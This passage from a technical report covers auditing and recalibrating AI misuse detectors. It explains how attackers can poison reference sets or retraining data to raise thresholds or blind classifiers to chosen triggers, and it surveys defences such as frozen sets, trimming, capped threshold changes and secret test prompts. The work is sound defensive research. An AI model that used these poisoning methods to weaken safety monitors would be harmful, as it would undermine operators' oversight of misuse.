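| Share of alarms that are benign | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 44 |
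| 50% | 400 |
| 10% | 3,600 |

Measuring a 1% FPR with the same precision from a random sample of all traffic would take about 40,000 labels. The saving is greatest when misuse is rare, because nearly all alarms are then false and the alarm rate is already close to the FPR.

To choose a new threshold, the operator also needs labels from just below the old one. A stratified audit divides traffic into score bands and labels a random sample from each. Suppose an audit of 100,000 requests finds:

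| Score band | Requests | Labelled | Benign | Estimated benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 500 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Next 0.5% | 500 | 100 | 80 | 400 |
| Next 0.5% | 500 | 100 | 95 | 475 |
| Remaining 98.5% | 98,500 | 200 | 200 | 98,500 |

Each label in the top three bands represents five requests, and each label in the last band represents about 490. Without these weights, the operator would estimate from the audit that 17% of traffic is harmful instead of about 0.4%. Flagging the top 1% of requests would give an estimated 600 false alarms, an FPR of 0.60% with a margin of about 0.06 percentage points. The operator can reach a 1% FPR by lowering the threshold until the detector flags about the top 1.4%.

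The same audit gives only a loose estimate of the detection rate. None of the 200 requests labelled in the last band was misuse, but by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of that band could still be harmful. That would be nearly 1,500 missed requests, compared with about 425 harmful ones in the other bands. The detection rate at the top-1% cut could therefore be anywhere from about 21% to over 90%. Limiting the possible misses to 100 would take about 3,000 labels in the last band, all of them benign.

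*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar system for estimating how common prohibited content is. The system uses a classifier's scores to help choose items and weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. It also flags estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted positives. In the audit above, a single harmful request in the last band would add about 490 to the estimated total.

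### Adding machine labels

A language model can label far more requests than people can, but treating its labels as correct can greatly overestimate prevalence when misuse is rare. Suppose the labeller catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly marks 2% of benign ones as harmful. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, its labels would give an estimate of 2.1%, about 21 times the true rate. False positives affect the estimate far more than misses do because benign requests are much more common.

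Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the machine's average error. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if people judge alarm $i$ benign and 0 otherwise, and let $g_i$ be the machine's answer to the same question. With $L$ alarms labelled by both and $U$ others labelled only by the machine, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat q = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{machine only}} g_i + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{both}} (Z_i-\lambda g_i).$$

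The number $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the machine. For any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the machine is biased, provided that people label a random sample of the alarms.

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the machine labels 55% of 10,000 alarms benign. People then label another 150 alarms and mark 52% benign, while the machine labels 58% of the same 150 benign. The machine's figure is 6 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is $55\%-6\% = 49\%$.

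With the best $\lambda$ and many machine labels, the number of human labels needed falls to about $1-\rho^2$ times the number needed without machine labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and machine labels. If half of all alarms are benign, ±10% precision takes 400 human labels without machine labels, 300 with a correlation of 0.5, and about 150 with a correlation of 0.8. If the machine labels are uninformative, they don't reduce the number of human labels needed, and the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) give the classical sample sizes. An operator can apply the method within each score band and then combine the estimates using the bands' weights.

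The correction assumes that the human labels are right. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe how people tend to miss more positives when positives are rare. This is a particular risk for reviewers of low-scoring traffic, where almost everything is benign. Epping and Caplin recommend adjusting how often positives appear among the test items on which labellers get feedback, asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and recalibrating those probabilities. An operator auditing for misuse could also mix known attacks into the review queue and measure how many the reviewers miss.

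## Protecting recalibration from manipulated data

When an operator recalibrates on stored prompts or live traffic, whoever supplied those prompts can influence the threshold. If the allowed false-positive rate is low, a few prompts can disable the detector, because a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 prompts depends on only about ten of them.

### Why a few prompts can move the threshold

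Suppose the operator resets the threshold on a reference set of $n$ benign prompts, and an attacker adds $k$ prompts that score higher than all of them. The operator places the threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the $n+k$ prompts lies above it. The planted prompts take up $k$ of those places, so the false-positive rate (FPR) on benign prompts falls to

$$\text{FPR} = \alpha - (1-\alpha)\,\frac{k}{n}.$$

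With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% budget, five planted prompts halve the FPR. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores, this lowers detection from 37% to 28%. At about ten planted prompts, the FPR reaches zero and the threshold depends only on how high the planted prompts score.

A more cautious threshold is easier to manipulate. The order-statistic rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores, so an attacker can push it above every benign prompt by planting five prompts. A larger reference set raises the number of prompts the attacker needs but not the share of the set. With 10,000 prompts, the attacker needs about 100 at a 1% budget and ten at a 0.1% budget.

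Low-scoring prompts do much less damage, so the main danger is a threshold that is too high. Adding $k$ low-scoring prompts raises the FPR only to $\alpha(1+k/n)$, so an attacker would have to double the size of the reference set to double the FPR.

### Contamination after a model update

Shire and Kim measured this effect in the nine tests from the first phase of their study of model updates. They took the harmful prompts that the old probe scored highest on the new model and put them into reference sets of 1,000 prompts. With clean data, resetting the threshold gave detection rates between 35% and 72%.

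| Method | Smallest tested share that cost 10 points of detection | Detection with 1% planted | Detection with 2% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting the threshold on benign prompts | 0.5% in four tests, 1% in five | 0.6% to 1.7% | not reported |
| Quantile transfer on traffic | 1% in all nine | 15.3% to 48.9% | 0.9% to 1.8% |
| Restandardisation on traffic | 10% on Aegis 2.0, 25% on WildGuardMix | not reported | not reported |

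Quantile transfer held up slightly better because its threshold flags more prompts. It keeps the old threshold's flag rate, which was about 14 to 17 per 1,000 because 1% of the traffic was already harmful. Ten planted prompts per 1,000 leave room to flag a few others, but twenty leave none. Restandardisation tolerated much more contamination, but its FPR was far above the target even on clean traffic.

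Realignment was much less sensitive. With up to 1% planted prompts, its FPR changed by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 tests, although Shire and Kim had predicted that it would in at least 80% of them. This is probably because realignment fits its map to all 1,000 prompts and doesn't change the threshold, so ten unusual prompts have little effect. But the operator still has to reset the threshold after realigning, and that step remains vulnerable to planted prompts.

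The check that estimates the FPR from the mean and standard deviation of benign scores offers limited protection. Planted prompts chosen to avoid triggering a warning reduced detection less than those chosen without that constraint, wherever the two could be compared. But in 22 of 36 combinations of test and method, the check already gave a warning on clean data, so a warning would not have revealed the contamination.

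These experiments assume that the attacker can write to the reference set, and Shire and Kim don't claim that anyone has this access to a real system. They also found that a party that controls the model update could lower detection for one of three targeted harm categories without triggering the checks that need no new labels.

### Older work on anomaly detectors

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a similar problem in a detector that learns from network traffic. The detector flags any request farther than a fixed radius from the average of past requests. Because the average moves as new requests arrive, an attacker can send requests just inside the boundary and gradually shift the average towards an attack.

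Let $D$ be the distance, in radii, that the average moves after $i$ planted requests, and let $n$ be the number of requests the detector starts with.

| Setting | Movement of the average |
|---|---|
| Detector remembers every request | $D \le \ln(1+i/n)$ |
| Detector remembers $n$ requests, attacker sends all new ones | $D = i/n$ |
| Detector remembers $n$ requests, attacker sends a share $\nu$ of new ones | $D \le \nu/(1-\nu)$ on average |

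Moving the average by three radii takes about $19n$ planted requests if the detector keeps all past requests, and $3n$ if it keeps only $n$ of them. Keeping them all makes poisoning harder, but it also prevents the detector from adapting to genuine changes. The third row is more useful to a defender, because an attack that needs a larger movement will usually fail however long it continues.

Kloft and Laskov applied this bound to web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of traffic, depending on the exploit. For one exploit predicted to require 15.2%, a simulated attack succeeded with 16% of traffic and failed with 14%.

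An extreme quantile is much easier to manipulate than this average. An attacker who controls 1% of traffic moves the average by about 1% of the radius, but the same share of a reference set can raise a 1% threshold above the score of every benign prompt.

Kloft and Laskov also analysed a safeguard that stops learning and restores an earlier state when the FPR rises above a limit. For a misuse detector, the operator would also need to set a minimum FPR, because planted high-scoring prompts reduce the FPR. The operator can check for this with a small trusted set of benign prompts. If a threshold has a true FPR of 1%, the chance that it flags none of 1,000 independent benign prompts is 0.004%.

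### Poisoned retraining and adaptation

Retraining gives attackers more control than a threshold reset does, because it can change how the detector scores one particular kind of prompt. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) tested this on Rapid Response, a method Anthropic uses in its safeguards. Rapid Response generates variants of newly discovered jailbreaks and retrains a classifier on them. The attackers could submit jailbreaks but couldn't alter benign examples or labels.

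By manipulating 18 submitted jailbreaks, an attacker could contaminate 1% of the 6,000 training examples. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, the retrained classifier flagged every harmless question in HTML format but at most 0.3% of similar questions in four other formats. This would be hard to see in the overall false positive rate if few users write in HTML. Another version of the attack made the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful prompts that contained a feature chosen by the attacker. The classifier reads text, so the exact rates may not apply to probes.

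They also point out that extra false alarms can indirectly reduce detection, because the operator may raise the threshold to stop them. Piet and colleagues found that self-training worked on data that contained no deliberate attempt to manipulate the retraining.

Test-time adaptation, in which a model updates its parameters on the unlabelled inputs it receives, has the same weakness. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) notes that the method implicitly assumes that incoming data is trustworthy. The paper's attack is designed to change predictions only for inputs that carry a trigger, so performance on other inputs looks normal.

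Screening data before an update can help, but results depend on the method. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) studies language models that keep learning during a chat. Input screening flagged every series of attack messages before its final request, while a perplexity-based detector missed every successful attack on Qwen3-8B.

### Securing the reference set

The most direct defence is a reference set that no user can write to, which Shire and Kim recommend. The operator can freeze the set and store its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone edited the data. Freezing doesn't remove prompts that an attacker planted earlier. A frozen set also becomes outdated, and replacing it with prompts written by staff brings back the errors of calibrating on curated data.

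Refreshing the calibration set from live traffic lets users influence it again, and the sampling rule affects how easily. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and the operator samples 1,000 of them at random. An attacker needs to send about 10,000 requests to get ten into the sample, which a single script could do. If the operator instead samples 1,000 accounts and takes one request from each, the attacker needs to control about 1% of all accounts to get ten requests in, or 1,000 accounts on a service with 100,000.

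This limit gives heavy users too little weight, so the estimated FPR per request can be too low, as it can when duplicates are deleted. Giving heavy users their full weight fixes this but restores the attacker's influence. The limit also assumes that accounts are hard to obtain. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes attacks on a model shared by many clients, in which some compromised clients submit data designed to look ordinary.

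Trimming protects against a limited number of planted prompts. To tolerate $k$ of them, the operator discards the $k$ highest of the $n$ scores before setting the threshold. If no prompts were planted, this adds about $k/n$ to the FPR. Discarding ten scores raises a 1% FPR to about 2% when $n$ is 1,000, but only to about 1.1% when $n$ is 10,000.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the same kind of worst-case reasoning for classifiers that output a set of possible labels. It calculates how far an attacker could move the quantile by altering at most $k$ calibration examples, then makes the sets more conservative to compensate. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on how often such sets contain the right label when an attacker alters both calibration and test inputs.

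Another approach is to calibrate on several separate subsets of the data. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) includes a label in the prediction set only if a majority of the subsets support it. An operator could similarly compute a threshold for each of the last nine weeks and use the median. An attacker who contaminates four of the weeks can't push the median above the highest clean threshold. But a real change in traffic also has to last five weeks before the median fully reflects it.

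A person can also quickly read the prompts that determine the threshold, since there are only about ten or twenty in a set of 1,000. The reviewer can remove harmful prompts and look for clusters from new accounts. Removing prompts only because they score highly would make the threshold too low, but a benign prompt with an unusually high score could still come from an attacker.

### Capping changes to the threshold

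An operator can cap how far the threshold may move at each recalibration unless someone reviews the change. The cap limits the damage from one contaminated reference set, but it also delays the response to genuine drift.

Suppose benign scores have a standard deviation of 1, the threshold starts at 2.33 for a 1% FPR, and the operator recalibrates weekly, moving the threshold by at most 0.1 each time. The table compares a genuine rise of 0.5 in every score with an attack in which scores don't change but planted prompts push the threshold up by the full 0.1 each week.

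| Weekly updates | Threshold | FPR after genuine drift | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 3.4% | 37% |
| 1 | 2.43 | 2.7% | 34% |
| 2 | 2.53 | 2.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 4 | 2.73 | 1.3% | 23% |
| 5 | 2.83 | 1.0% | 20% |

Capping the change in each update delays the correction for genuine drift, which the first update would otherwise complete. In a service that receives 100,000 benign requests a day, this delay would cause about 27,000 extra false alarms over the four weeks after that update. Even with the cap, a patient attacker could nearly halve detection in five weeks, so the operator should also limit the total change since the last review.

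The cap has to be larger than ordinary sampling noise. If the operator draws a new set of 1,000 prompts each week, the threshold will move by more than 0.1 in about 55% of weeks even when nothing else has changed. With 10,000 prompts, this falls to about 6%. A model update can require a much larger change, so the operator should promptly review changes beyond the cap instead of rejecting them automatically.

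### Secret harmful prompts

The operator can check that the detector still catches misuse by keeping a set of labelled harmful prompts that only a small group has seen, and scoring them again after every change to the model, probe or threshold. If detection falls by ten percentage points, the detector will flag about five fewer prompts in a set of 50.

Shire and Kim tested this check against their attack on the model update, using 47 to 99 prompts for each of the three harm categories. At the stronger attack setting, eight attacked models lost at least ten points of detection in the targeted category. The check flagged all eight, including the three that the other checks had missed. It raised no false alarms in 603 comparisons without an attack, but they had chosen its alarm level to ensure this. Its estimate of how much detection had fallen was within a factor of 1.5 of the true loss in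 only five of nine cases.

This protection requires collecting labelled prompts for every important harm category, keeping them secret and replacing any that leak. A category without such prompts has no protection. An alarm doesn't prove that an attack took place, because a legitimate model update can also lower detection.

### Tests against attackers who know the defence

A defence that works against a fixed attack may fail once the attacker knows about it. The evidence on this differs widely between defences:

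| Defence | Attacker considered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set closed to users | Has no access to the set | No attack on the restriction itself |
| Limit on the attacker's share of traffic | Knows the detector, its data and its current state | Proof and web-traffic tests by Kloft and Laskov |
| Worst-case correction or majority vote | Alters calibration data in any way within a stated limit | Proofs for conformal prediction sets |
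| Cap on threshold changes | Moves the threshold by the full amount each week | Only the calculation above |
| Secret harmful prompts | Knows the probe and threshold but doesn't adapt to this check | Experiments by Shire and Kim |

The best-tested defences come from work on other kinds of detector. The check with secret prompts comes closest to a misuse probe's setting, but Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack's results. They explicitly exclude attackers who know the secret prompts. Such an attacker could try to preserve detection on those prompts while reducing it elsewhere.
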